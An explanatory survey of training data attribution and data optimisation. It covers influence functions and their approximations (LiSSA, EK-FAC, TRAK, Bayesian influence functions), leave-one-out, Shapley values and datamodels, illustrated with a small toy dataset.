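# Data attribution and data optimisation: tracing model behaviour to training data and changing the data to control it

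## What it means to trace behaviour to training data, and to change the data

Data attribution, which many papers call training data attribution, is the study of how a trained machine-learning model's behaviour depends on the particular examples in its training data. Data optimisation is the practice of selecting, weighting, rewriting or removing training examples to change some chosen measure of the next model. Statisticians had long studied how much one unusual observation affects a fitted line, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied their main tool, influence functions, to neural networks. Researchers now use attribution to look for mislabelled examples, find where a language model learned a claim or a habit, reduce bias, and study how much one person's data affects a model.

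### How training turns examples into a model

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such models learn to do tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. It describes information flowing through layers of connected units, and a training algorithm that adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Those strengths are the parameters. Engineers often call them "weights", which can be confusing here because data attribution also assigns weights to examples.

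The training algorithm scores the model's mistakes with a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on an example and small when it does well. For a model that predicts a quantity, the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted and true values. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time with the next batch.

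Each training example changes the model's parameters, and every later example changes them further. The final parameters contain no record of which example caused which change, and this is the basic reason attribution takes work.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Researchers can study the influence of data in either stage, but a few thousand fine-tuning examples are far easier to study than a large part of the public web.

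### One notation for the whole problem

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses a notation general enough for nearly every method in the field. Given a pool of n possible training examples, it represents a choice of training data as a list of data weights, w = (w₁, …, wₙ), where wᵢ multiplies the loss on example i during training. A weight of 1 treats the example normally, 0 leaves it out, and 2 counts it twice.

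The learning algorithm A takes the data weights and returns a trained model. Everything about training apart from the data belongs to A: the network's design, the size of the steps, and so on. The measurement φ takes the trained model and returns a single number, for instance its loss on one test question. (The test input or output that the researcher wants to explain is the query.) Putting the two together gives

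f(w) = φ(A(w)),

a function that goes straight from a choice of data to a piece of behaviour.

Computing f for even one new w requires training a model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) defines a data attribution method as a function that takes a test input and a training set and returns one score per training example. The obvious way to get those scores is to leave out each example in turn and retrain, which takes n extra training runs for n examples. Most methods in the field are attempts to approximate f without those extra runs.

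An attribution always applies to the measurement φ that was chosen to represent a behaviour. Rudeness, for example, could be measured by the loss on one particular rude reply or by the share of replies that a classifier flags as rude, and the two may depend on quite different training examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark score samples one facet of a capability and does not define it.

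### Deleting, reweighting and replacing

A data set of three numbers is enough to show where people go wrong. Take the pool {1, 2, 9} and a model with a single parameter θ, which it gives as its prediction every time. With squared distance as the loss, A picks the θ that minimises

w₁(θ − 1)² + w₂(θ − 2)² + w₃(θ − 9)²,

and the solution is the weighted mean, (w₁ + 2w₂ + 9w₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃). With every weight at 1 the prediction is 12/3 = 4. Let φ be the prediction itself. How much does that 4 owe to the 9?

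| Change to the data | Calculation | New prediction | Difference from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 9 | (1 + 2) / 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Double the weight of the 9 | (1 + 2 + 18) / 4 | 5.25 | +1.25 |
| Replace the 9 by a 3 | (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 | 2 | −2 |

These are all exact, reasonable answers to "what is the effect of the 9?", because the question can refer to deleting, doubling or replacing it. Deletion and doubling each change the weight by one unit, but deletion shifts the prediction twice as far. Replacing the 9 with a 3 can't be reduced to either of them. In the notation, it requires enlarging the pool to {1, 2, 9, 3} and moving the weights from (1, 1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 1), which is a deletion and an addition at once. Adding the 3 alone lowers the prediction by 0.25, and deleting the 9 alone lowers it by 2.5. Summing those effects would put the prediction at 1.25, but it is actually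 2.

Koh and Liang already distinguished two of these counterfactuals by asking what would happen without a training point and what would happen if its values were slightly different. Deletion and reweighting are more closely related. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) treats deletion as a special case of downweighting, in which the weight falls to zero. But the effect of reducing the weight slightly does not determine the effect of reducing it to zero. Matlin and colleagues conclude more generally that an estimate of one action's effect does not justify a different action.

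The mistake can reverse the practical advice. Suppose the correct answer to a test question is 3, and let φ now be the squared error on it. The full data set predicts 4, so the error is 1. Slightly more weight on the 9 would move the prediction further from 3 and raise the error, so the 9 has a positive influence score. (An influence function, the derivative of f with respect to one data weight, gives this kind of score.) When the measurement is a loss, Zhu and Cangelosi read a positive score as the sign of a harmful example. A developer who therefore removes the 9 will get a prediction of 1.5 and an error of 2.25, because the score describes only the effect of a small change in weight and removal is a large one. Halving the weight of the 9 would have given a prediction of exactly 3.

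The mean has one solution for each data set, but a neural network trained twice on the same data can end up with different parameters, depending on its random starting point and the order of the examples. This makes "train it without this example" ambiguous. Bae and colleagues distinguish between retraining from a new random start and retraining from the current model's parameters, and the two may produce different parameters.

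An attribution question can concern a training recipe or one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction of f(w) into two parts. The first is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome over many runs, which a better method can shrink. The second is the scatter of the runs around their average, which no attribution method can reduce because the data are the same in every run. They propose fixing the starting point and the data order instead, so that A returns a single model for each w and the scatter disappears. A person who wants to know whether their essay shaped a chatbot already on sale is asking about one model, while a developer planning the next training run mostly wants the average.

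Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, found the field's definitions of influence to be "in places orthogonal", so two methods using different definitions can disagree about an example without either being wrong.

### Shaping an answer and supporting it

In research on language models, "attribution" often refers instead to citing a source that backs up what the model wrote. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution, and calls tracing an output to training data contributive attribution. Its running example is a model that answers "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers".

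Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a model's answer. A source supports the answer if it contains the same words, a paraphrase, or something from which the answer follows. It doesn't matter whether the model trained on the source, and the same sources would support the same answer from a different model.

Contributive attribution finds the training data that shaped the answer by testing how the model would have responded had it trained without a given source. One version compares the loss on the original answer with and without the source. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing what the two answers claim instead. If the model trained without a certain page replied "3,475,000 meters", the page would not count as a contributor, because the claim is unchanged. If it replied "At least 3,000 kilometers", the page would count. The version based on loss doesn't make this distinction,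 because the loss can change a lot in either case.

The two kinds of attribution can identify entirely different documents. Suppose a thousand web pages in the training data give the moon's diameter. Each one corroborates the model's answer, but deleting any single page might change nothing, because 999 remain. A page about bridges that never mentions the moon could still contribute to the answer if it helped the model learn that questions about size call for a number and a unit. A search tool that finds passages resembling an answer provides corroborative attribution, even when it searches the training corpus, because it does not measure what would change without those passages.

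The kind of attribution needed depends on the task. A reader checking a fact needs sources that corroborate it, while a developer who wants to stop a model from repeating a falsehood needs to know which training data contributed to it. Some tasks require both. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a developer looking for misleading sources behind a wrong answer needs documents that influenced the model and also state the error.

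### Why the most influential data need not be the most useful next

Contributive attribution describes how examples affected a model that has already been trained. Matlin and colleagues argue that if some examples did most for a desirable ability, it does not follow that we should train on more like them. The toy model supports this, because the effect of each example depends on what the model has already learned. Trained on {1, 2}, it predicts 1.5. Adding a 9 raises the prediction by 2.5, to 4. A second, identical 9 raises it by only 1.25, and a third by 0.75.

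The value of a piece of training data to a language model can rise or fall during training. Text that helped form an ability may add little once the model has that ability, and text that did almost nothing early on may become useful after the model has learned the prerequisites. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a data change as the resulting change in a metric, given the model's current state, the rest of the data mixture and the remaining training budget. An attribution score computed on a finished model does not account for any of these conditions in the next model's training.

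They want attribution to provide an explanation instead, because a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. If someone can identify what the top documents have in common, that property can become a rule for choosing new data, and other researchers can test the rule on a corpus that wasn't used to derive it. Their paper is a position paper with no new experiments, but it says its position would be refuted if rules derived from attribution failed to beat less compute-intensive ways of choosing data when both used the same total compute, including the compute for attribution. That seems the right standard, because if attribution only matches a simple filter that needs much less compute, the extra compute isn't justified for selecting data, though attribution may still be useful for other purposes.

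### From behaviour to data, and from data to behaviour

Researchers can use the same function f to interpret a model, by finding which data weights a given behaviour φ depends on, or to control it, by choosing new data weights or new data to change φ. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) connect these two uses in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, arguing that the field should judge explanations of models by the decisions they make possible. One of their examples is using influence functions to curate data.

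Controlling a model's behaviour through its training data requires more information than tracing the behaviour to that data. For tracing, a rough ranking of the documents may be enough to show a person which ones to read. A developer about to drop a tenth of the corpus needs to know how much removing all those examples together will change the behaviour, and how it will affect every other behaviour that matters.

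Both uses differ from the better-known kind of interpretability that studies neurons and circuits (small groups of connected parts that carry out a recognisable job). *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares the approaches. Component attribution measures how a neuron or circuit contributes to an output, mainly by studying a finished model as it runs, whereas data attribution traces the output back to the training data. Zhang and colleagues stress that the two share many techniques, since both disturb something and watch the output, or use gradients to estimate what a disturbance would do. The big practical difference is that data attribution takes far more compute to check, because it means removing a document and training the model again rather than switching off a neuron and rerunning the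 model.

Even a complete description of a circuit would not explain why the model has it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) combines circuit analysis with data attribution through an unusual choice of φ, a score for how well one internal part of the model performs its function, such as continuing patterns from earlier in the text. Attribution then estimates which training examples caused that part to form.

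### What kinds of study can settle

The most direct check on an attribution method is a retraining test. Researchers change the data, train again, and compare the actual change in the measurement with the predicted one. They often do this for many random subsets of the data and summarise the results with a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score. The test can show that attribution scores predict the effect of changing the data, but only for the kinds of change tested and on models small enough to train repeatedly.

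An easier way to test a method is to plant examples that it should find. Researchers flip some labels, or insert poisoned examples or invented facts, and check whether the method ranks them near the top. Success shows that the method can find planted examples of that kind, but natural errors may be harder to spot. A high rank also doesn't show how large an example's effect is.

In tracing studies, researchers apply an attribution method to a real language model and read the documents that score highest. This is a good way to generate hypotheses about where a behaviour came from, but usually nobody knows the true answer. Matlin and colleagues also urge caution in interpreting these documents, because a shared topic, a common source or overlapping wording can each produce the same score.

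The natural way to study data optimisation is to train two models that differ only in their data and compare them. This can show that a change to the data helped, on the measures and at the scale of the experiment, but the theory that suggested the change may still be wrong. Work on bias correction needs the same comparison, with results for each group of people as well as overall accuracy, because the average can improve while one group does worse.

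Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. The ideal audit compares the altered model with one trained without that data. When training the second model would take too much compute, auditors try to extract the supposedly removed information or to restore it with a little further training. Recovering the information shows that the removal failed, but failing to recover it is inconclusive, because a better attack might succeed.

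## Influence functions: estimating an example's effect from one trained model

An influence function estimates an example's effect from a single trained model, using only derivatives taken at the model's final parameters. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations can't change much. In his 1974 paper *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Frank Hampel worked out how an estimate responds to a tiny extra amount of data at a given value. Dennis Cook and other statisticians developed related tools for regression in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly on small data sets. Koh and Liang cite one study with 24 observations and 10 parameters, which is small enough that exact calculation is easy. In 2017, they made the calculation feasible for neural networks.

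### From the optimality condition to a score

Write Lᵢ(θ) for the loss of parameters θ on example i, and start with every data weight at 1. Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the total loss. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero in every direction, so the gradients of the individual losses cancel:

∇L₁(θ̂) + … + ∇Lₙ(θ̂) = 0.

This is the optimality condition. Now raise the weight of example i from 1 to 1 + ε and minimise again. The parameters move by some small amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradients must cancel once more, including the extra share from example i:

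Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇Lᵢ(θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

To solve for Δ we need to know how gradients change over a small step, which is the job of the Hessian, H. It is a square table with one row and one column for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the slope of the total loss along one parameter changes as another parameter moves. With a single parameter, H is just the curvature of the loss, large for a narrow valley and small for a wide one. Multiplying H by Δ gives approximately the change in the total gradient. The total gradient was zero at θ̂, so at θ̂ + Δ it is about HΔ. Treating example i's own gradient in the same way, with its own Hessian Hᵢ, turns the condition into

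HΔ + ε∇Lᵢ(θ̂) + εHᵢΔ ≈ 0.

The last term multiplies two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. What remains gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ̂), and dividing by ε gives the rate at which the parameters respond to the weight:

dθ̂/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ̂).

Here −∇Lᵢ is the direction in which example i pushes the parameters, and H⁻¹ converts the push into a movement, which is long where the valley is flat and short where it is steep. The last step is the chain rule. If ∇φ(θ̂) lists how fast the measurement rises with each parameter, then

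df/dwᵢ = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ̂).

This is the influence score. Deleting the example changes its weight by −1, so the estimated effect of deletion is minus the score, and the estimated effect of doubling the example is the score itself. (Koh and Liang define H as an average over examples instead of a sum, which puts a factor of 1/n into their estimates.)

Leaving out H⁻¹ and comparing only the two gradients can make harmful examples look helpful. Koh and Liang showed this with logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images is never negative either. With H⁻¹, many of them appeared harmful. H⁻¹ changes the scores because it accounts for the other training examples. If moving the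 parameters in some direction would barely raise their losses, a single example can move the model a long way in that direction.

### The toy mean, and why the estimate misses

For the pool {1, 2, 9}, the model predicts 4, and φ is the prediction itself. Each loss (θ − x)² has slope 2(θ − x) and curvature 2. At θ̂ = 4, the slope for the 9 is −10 and H is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the formula gives the 9 a score of 10/6 = 5/3.

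| Change to the 9 | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | −1.67 | −2.5 |
| Double its weight | +1.67 | +1.25 |

Both errors come from dropping the term εHᵢΔ in the derivation. Restoring it gives (6 + 2ε)Δ = 10ε, so Δ is exactly −2.5 at ε = −1 and +1.25 at ε = 1. Deleting the 9 removes its pull on the prediction and also a third of the curvature, so the prediction moves further than the linear estimate. Doubling the 9 adds curvature, so the prediction moves less than the estimate.

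The error in the linear estimate of a deletion depends on how much of the curvature the deleted example supplies along the directions in which it pushes the parameters. In a mean of n numbers, each number supplies 1/n of the curvature, and the estimate falls short of the true change by the same fraction, which is a third when n is 3 and 0.1% when n is 1,000. In richer models, one example's share can be large even in a large data set if there are as many parameters as examples.

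*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for the missing curvature. For logistic regression and similar models, it divides the ordinary estimate by 1 − h, where h, the leverage, is the example's own share of the curvature. In the toy problem, h = 2/6, so the estimate is multiplied by 1.5 and changes from −1.67 to −2.5. The rescaled score estimates the effect of deleting the example completely. For doubling the example, the toy problem would need a factor of 1/(1 + h) instead.

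The experiments covered sound, text and image classification, using logistic regression on features from fixed networks. The ordinary estimates were typically too small, most clearly when there were few examples relative to the number of parameters. Strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) brought the ordinary and rescaled estimates closer together. Rescaling is therefore a good default for estimating the effect of deleting examples from models of this kind. It does not address the other difficulties of deep networks, since each model tested had a single well-defined minimum.

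Researchers usually estimate a group's effect by adding up its examples' scores. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, object that this ignores interactions, for instance between near-duplicates. Suppose a model predicts the mean of the pool {1, 2, 9, 9}, which is 5.25. Adding the ordinary scores for the two 9s gives an estimate that deleting both will lower the prediction by 1.875, and adding the rescaled scores gives 2.5, but the true fall is 3.75. Rubinstein and Hopkins still add scores because it makes searching for influential groups fast. They bound the gap between their sum and a correction computed for the whole group, and the bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed and with the overlap between them.

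### Why nobody inverts H in a large network

With p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill four million terabytes at four bytes each.

Koh and Liang compute the score without forming H. The only product with H⁻¹ they need is H⁻¹∇φ, which they compute once per query and then multiply by each training example's gradient. Multiplying H by a vector takes about as much work as computing a gradient, so iterative methods can find H⁻¹∇φ by repeating such products. One such method, LiSSA, can find 1/6 in the toy example without dividing by 6. It starts with r = 1 and repeatedly replaces r with 1 + (1 − 0.1 × 6)r. The sequence runs 1, 1.4, 1.56, 1.624 and settles at 1.667, and multiplying this by the step size of 0.1 gives 1/6.

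In a network, LiSSA does the same with vectors, using a random batch of examples to estimate each product. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, however, the multiplier would be 0.999 instead of 0.4, and the sequence would take thousands of rounds to settle. Zhu and Cangelosi say LiSSA commonly needs thousands of iterations, which adds up to a lot of computation when each query requires its own run.

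#### Damping

Some directions have no curvature. If the toy model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts a + b, every pair that adds up to 4 is a minimum. The loss is flat along the line of these pairs, so H has no inverse. Damping adds a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of H, which raises the curvature in every direction by λ. The damped score of the 9 for this model's prediction is 20/(12 + λ), which is close to 5/3 when λ is small.

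Damping has little effect in directions where the curvature is much larger than λ, but strongly limits movement where the curvature is much smaller. With λ at 0.01, for example, damping cuts the response in a direction of curvature 0.0001 from 10,000 times the push to about 99 times. Practitioners often also replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters near the trained model. For the usual losses, G never has negative curvature, so G + λI (where I is the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere) always has an inverse.

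#### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces G with an approximation whose structure makes it easy to invert. As Zhu and Cangelosi explain, the method first treats each layer separately and ignores curvature between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G still has 10¹² entries.

But the gradient of those million weights on one example is the product of two short lists, the layer's 1,000 inputs and the slopes of the loss at its 1,000 outputs. An older method, K-FAC, averages the inputs and the slopes separately, as if they were independent. This gives two matrices, A for the inputs and Y for the slopes, with only a million entries each, and their inverses give the inverse of the whole block.

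The eigenvalue correction repairs part of the damage from that shortcut. A and Y together define a set of perpendicular directions for the layer's weights. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one afresh, by projecting gradients onto it and averaging the squares. If Q holds the directions and Λ the measured curvatures, then

(G + λI)⁻¹v ≈ Q(Λ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀv.

The method rotates the vector v into these directions, divides each coordinate by its curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back. The developer fits Q and Λ once and reuses them for every query. Researchers have applied the method to a language model with 52 billion parameters.

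Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's on large models. But their calculation assumes that EK-FAC has found the true directions of G, so it leaves out the errors from separating the layers and averaging separately. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that fitting on more data would not remove those errors. LiSSA's error shrinks with more computation, so the reason to prefer EK-FAC is its speed.

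#### Random projection and TRAK

Another remedy is to shrink the gradients. Tailor and colleagues, for example, draw a random matrix R with K rows and p columns, where K is far smaller than p, and replace each gradient g with the shorter vector Rg/√K. With high probability, the dot product of two shortened gradients is close to that of the originals. A matrix built from the shortened gradients is only K by K, which is small enough to invert directly.

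TRAK applies random projection to a network that it treats as linear around its trained parameters. For a classifier, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example i, and let ψᵢ be the projected gradient of the log-odds of that answer. Stack the ψᵢ as the rows of a table Ψ. When the measurement is the log-odds of the correct answer to a query q, the score from one model is

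ψ_qᵀ(ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ψᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This has the same structure as the influence score, with ΨᵀΨ in place of H but without the weights that the exact curvature of the loss would give each row. The gradient of the loss on example i is −(1 − pᵢ) times the gradient of its log-odds, and this minus sign cancels the one at the front of the influence score. Because of the factor 1 − pᵢ, an example that the model classifies correctly with near certainty gets a score near zero. TRAK averages over a few trained models to reduce noise in the scores.

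### The assumptions that deep networks break

These remedies make the formula computable, but its derivation assumes that training has converged, that the loss has a unique minimum, and that H has an inverse. It also requires the loss to have second derivatives, though Koh and Liang found they could replace a loss that has a sharp corner with a smooth approximation when computing scores.

Developers usually stop training a network before the loss reaches a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting. Comparing that network with one retrained to the minimum without an example mixes the effect of deleting the example with the effect of the extra training. Suppose training on {1, 2, 9} stops when the prediction is 3. Deleting the 9 and then training to the minimum gives 1.5, a change of −1.5. Training to the minimum with the 9 included would have given 4, so the deletion contributes −2.5 and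 the extra training +1.

A network with more parameters than examples can also have many minima. Near any of them, the loss may be flat in some directions, as it is along the line of pairs in the two-parameter example. In many networks, for instance, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every prediction unchanged.

Samyadeep Basu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that influence estimates for deep networks were fragile, because they often failed to predict the result of retraining. One response is to look for better estimates of what retraining does. Another is to ask what the damped formula estimates in a network that violates its assumptions, and three groups have given different answers.

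### A small response near the trained model

Bae and colleagues traced the disagreement with retraining to five sources. Two are approximation errors, from treating the response as linear and from computing H⁻¹∇L only roughly. The other three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. It starts from the trained model instead of a random start, damping keeps it close to that model, and it doesn't continue unfinished training. These three differences accounted for most of the disagreement in networks ranging from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model.

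They then wrote down the question that the damped formula does answer. Let θₛ be the parameters where training stopped, whether or not it had converged. The proximal Bregman response is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θₛ) + εLᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

Dⱼ measures how far the new prediction on example j is from the prediction at θₛ; for squared error, it is the squared difference. The middle term changes the weight of example i, and the last term penalises distance from θₛ. When ε is zero, θₛ is the minimum, so the optimality condition holds even for a half-trained network. The derivative of the minimiser with respect to ε, at ε = 0, is −(G + λI)⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θₛ), where G is now an average over examples. This is the damped formula that practitioners already used.

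On this account, a score estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the trained model slightly to fit one example better or worse while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed. The damping strength λ therefore helps define what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues found that a larger λ reduces both approximation errors but moves the estimate further from the result of retraining.

They argue that this response is good enough for most intended uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. That is plausible if the user only needs to know which examples pull on the model. The response is less helpful for predicting what would have happened without an example, because an example that tipped the network towards one of two very different solutions early in training might have little pull on the final model.

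### A shift in the distribution of trained models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the model from each training run as a draw from a distribution that the training data determine. Removing an example changes that distribution.

They prove, without assuming convexity (a single bowl-shaped loss), that influence functions describe such a change. The proof compares influence functions with a derivative taken through every step of training. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and training settles into a local minimum, this derivative converges, under some further conditions, to the influence function plus a component along the flat directions. The result replaces H⁻¹ with a version of the inverse that leaves out the flat directions. It gives 5/3 for the prediction in the two-parameter toy example, since moving along the line of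 pairs that add up to 4 doesn't change their sum.

A score then describes how to shift a trained model's parameters. Adding the estimated change for deleting an example gives approximately a random draw from the models one would get by training without it. A set of models shifted this way can show changes that an average misses. In one small regression problem, removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing a neighbouring point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs.

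This view also offers a different explanation for why influence estimates poorly match the effects of deleting single examples. Deleting one example changes the distribution so little that noise between runs hides the change, so a good method could look bad if the model is retrained only once or twice for each deletion.

The proof's conditions still exclude many cases. The example's gradient must have no component along the flat directions of the total loss, or the derivative through training diverges. This condition is met for directions that leave every prediction unchanged, such as the doubling and halving of weights, but a network may also have directions along which the total loss is flat and a particular example's loss is not. The theorem also describes the limit of very long training, which most language models never approach.

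### An average over nearby models

Kreer and colleagues remove H from the calculation altogether. Imagine a cloud of parameter settings in which θ has probability proportional to exp(−ΣⱼwⱼLⱼ(θ)), so that settings with low loss are common. Raising wᵢ makes settings with a high loss on example i rarer. If those settings also tend to have a high measurement, the average measurement falls. The exact relation is

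dE[φ]/dwᵢ = −Cov(Lᵢ, φ),

where E is the average over the cloud and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. This is the Bayesian influence function. In the toy the cloud is a bell curve centred on 4 with variance 1/6. The covariance of (θ − 9)² with θ is −10/6, so the score is 5/3, the same as before, with no Hessian to invert. For losses that aren't quadratic the two scores differ, because the covariance also responds to the shape of the loss beyond its curvature.

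For a real network, Kreer and colleagues keep the cloud of models near the trained one by penalising distance from it, much as damping does. They sample from the cloud by adding random noise to ordinary training steps, and record the losses on the training examples and the queries at each sample. The score therefore measures the average response of the models around the trained one. It depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user allows, and they acknowledge that no well-understood rule exists for choosing the width.

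The method replaces EK-FAC's structural errors with sampling errors. More samples help, but the scores may still be wrong if the sampler explores the neighbourhood badly. Kreer and colleagues suspect this is why their method did worse than EK-FAC on a small fine-tuned language model.

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on small image networks. On the largest language models timed, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster, partly because EK-FAC has to finish all its fitting before it can score any query. Retraining required too much compute at that scale, so the comparison there covered the methods' compute requirements and not their accuracy against retraining. In slides for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the Bayesian method's current limits as models of about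 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text.

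## Estimates from many retrained models and from the whole training run

Influence functions start from a finished model and estimate what a small change in the data would have done to it. Other methods train more models and measure the effects directly, or go back through the training run and work out how much of each example's effect remained at the end. Most of these methods take far more computation. They also measure different things, so one method can give an example a score of zero while another gives it a third of the credit.

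### Leave-one-out

The simplest method is to train on the full data set D, train again without example i, and take the difference in performance. Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained only on the subset S, which is f with a weight of 1 on the examples in S and 0 on the rest. The leave-one-out value of example i is then V(D) − V(D∖{i}).

Suppose a data set contains an example A, an exact copy A′ and an unrelated example B. Training on A, A′ or both adds 60 points of performance, and training on B adds 30, so the full set scores 90. Deleting only A or only A′ changes nothing because the other copy remains, while deleting B lowers the score by 30. Leave-one-out therefore assigns 0 to A, 0 to A′ and 30 to B.

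These numbers are correct for deleting exactly one example, but a developer who deletes both copies because each scored zero will lose 60 points.

Leave-one-out takes an extra training run for every example, and for neural networks it can take several runs per example to average out random variation between runs.

### Shapley values: dividing the credit

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data by treating each example as a member of the group and the model's performance as the earnings. The Shapley value of example i is

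sᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size as S. In words, it is the average improvement from adding example i when the examples arrive in a random order.

Adding A gives an improvement of 60 if the training set is empty or contains only B, and 0 if it already contains A′. The formula gives A a Shapley value of (60/1 + 60/2 + 0/2 + 0/1)/3 = 30. A′ also gets 30 by symmetry, and B gets 30 because it always adds 30.

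Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by three conditions that a fair valuation should meet. An example gets zero if adding it to a subset never changes the performance score. Two examples get equal values if adding either one to the same subset always changes the score by the same amount. If the score is a sum of separate scores, such as one for each test question, an example's value is the sum of its values on those scores.

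Leave-one-out meets all three conditions, although Ghorbani and Zou say that it fails them and that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiple, meets them. For instance, leave-one-out gives A and A′ equal values, and the effect of a deletion on a sum of scores is the sum of its effects on the individual scores. Leave-one-out lacks a further property, efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the total performance. Its values add up to only 30, while the Shapley values add up to 90. The Shapley value is the only solution that meets the three conditions and efficiency.

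The axioms therefore matter most to someone dividing a fixed amount of credit or money. They don't make the Shapley value better at predicting the effect of a deletion. For example, A has a value of 30, but deleting it loses nothing.

They also don't prevent every kind of unfairness. If the owner of A′ submits a second copy of it, each of the three interchangeable copies gets 20, and the owner's total rises from 30 to 40. Ghorbani and Zou allow a "source" to be a whole set of examples, and valuing each owner as a single source would bring the total back to 30. They valued 22 UK health centres this way, and the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suspect this is because age, the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients there.

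Ghorbani and Zou use paying people for their data as one of their motivating examples, but they don't propose paying anyone exactly their Shapley value.

Computing the values exactly requires training a model on every subset, which means more than a billion models for just 30 examples. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders. For each order, they add the examples one at a time, train a new model after each addition, and credit the added example with the change in score. They stop once the score is close to that of the full data set and treat the remaining changes as zero. In the order A, B, A′, for example, the score reaches 90 after two examples, so they don't need to train a third model. A single order through 1,000 examples can still take up to 1,000 training runs, and the estimate needs many orders.

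Gradient Shapley, a faster variant, makes one pass through the data for each ordering of the examples. It takes a gradient step on each example and credits that example with the change in performance right after the step. This gives up full retraining but makes the method practical for models trained by gradient descent.

### Datamodels: learning to predict the result of training

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a measurement from the list of examples in the training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a linear one,

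f(w) ≈ β₀ + β₁w₁ + … + βₙwₙ,

where each wᵢ is 1 if example i is in the training subset and 0 if it isn't. They fitted the coefficients by ordinary regression, with training runs as the data points. Each run used a random subset containing a fixed fraction α of the examples, and they recorded the resulting model's output on the query.

The output was the margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. Recording only whether the answer was right would have lost information about the model's confidence, and linear regression handles a continuous number better than a binary one.

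The main image experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so each datamodel has 50,000 coefficients to estimate. They used the lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, on the assumption that one prediction doesn't depend on every training image.

For α = 50%, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models. Each took about 17 seconds on one graphics processor. A machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day, so it would take about a week to train them all. The same models can be used for every query, because a researcher can record each model's output on any number of images. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels for all 10,000 test images and all 50,000 training images. For each training image, they used only the models that hadn't trained on it.

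*DsDm* (2024) notes that regression finds the true coefficients of the linear datamodel given enough training runs, but that collecting those runs takes a lot of compute. Pretraining a large language model 300,000 times is impractical.

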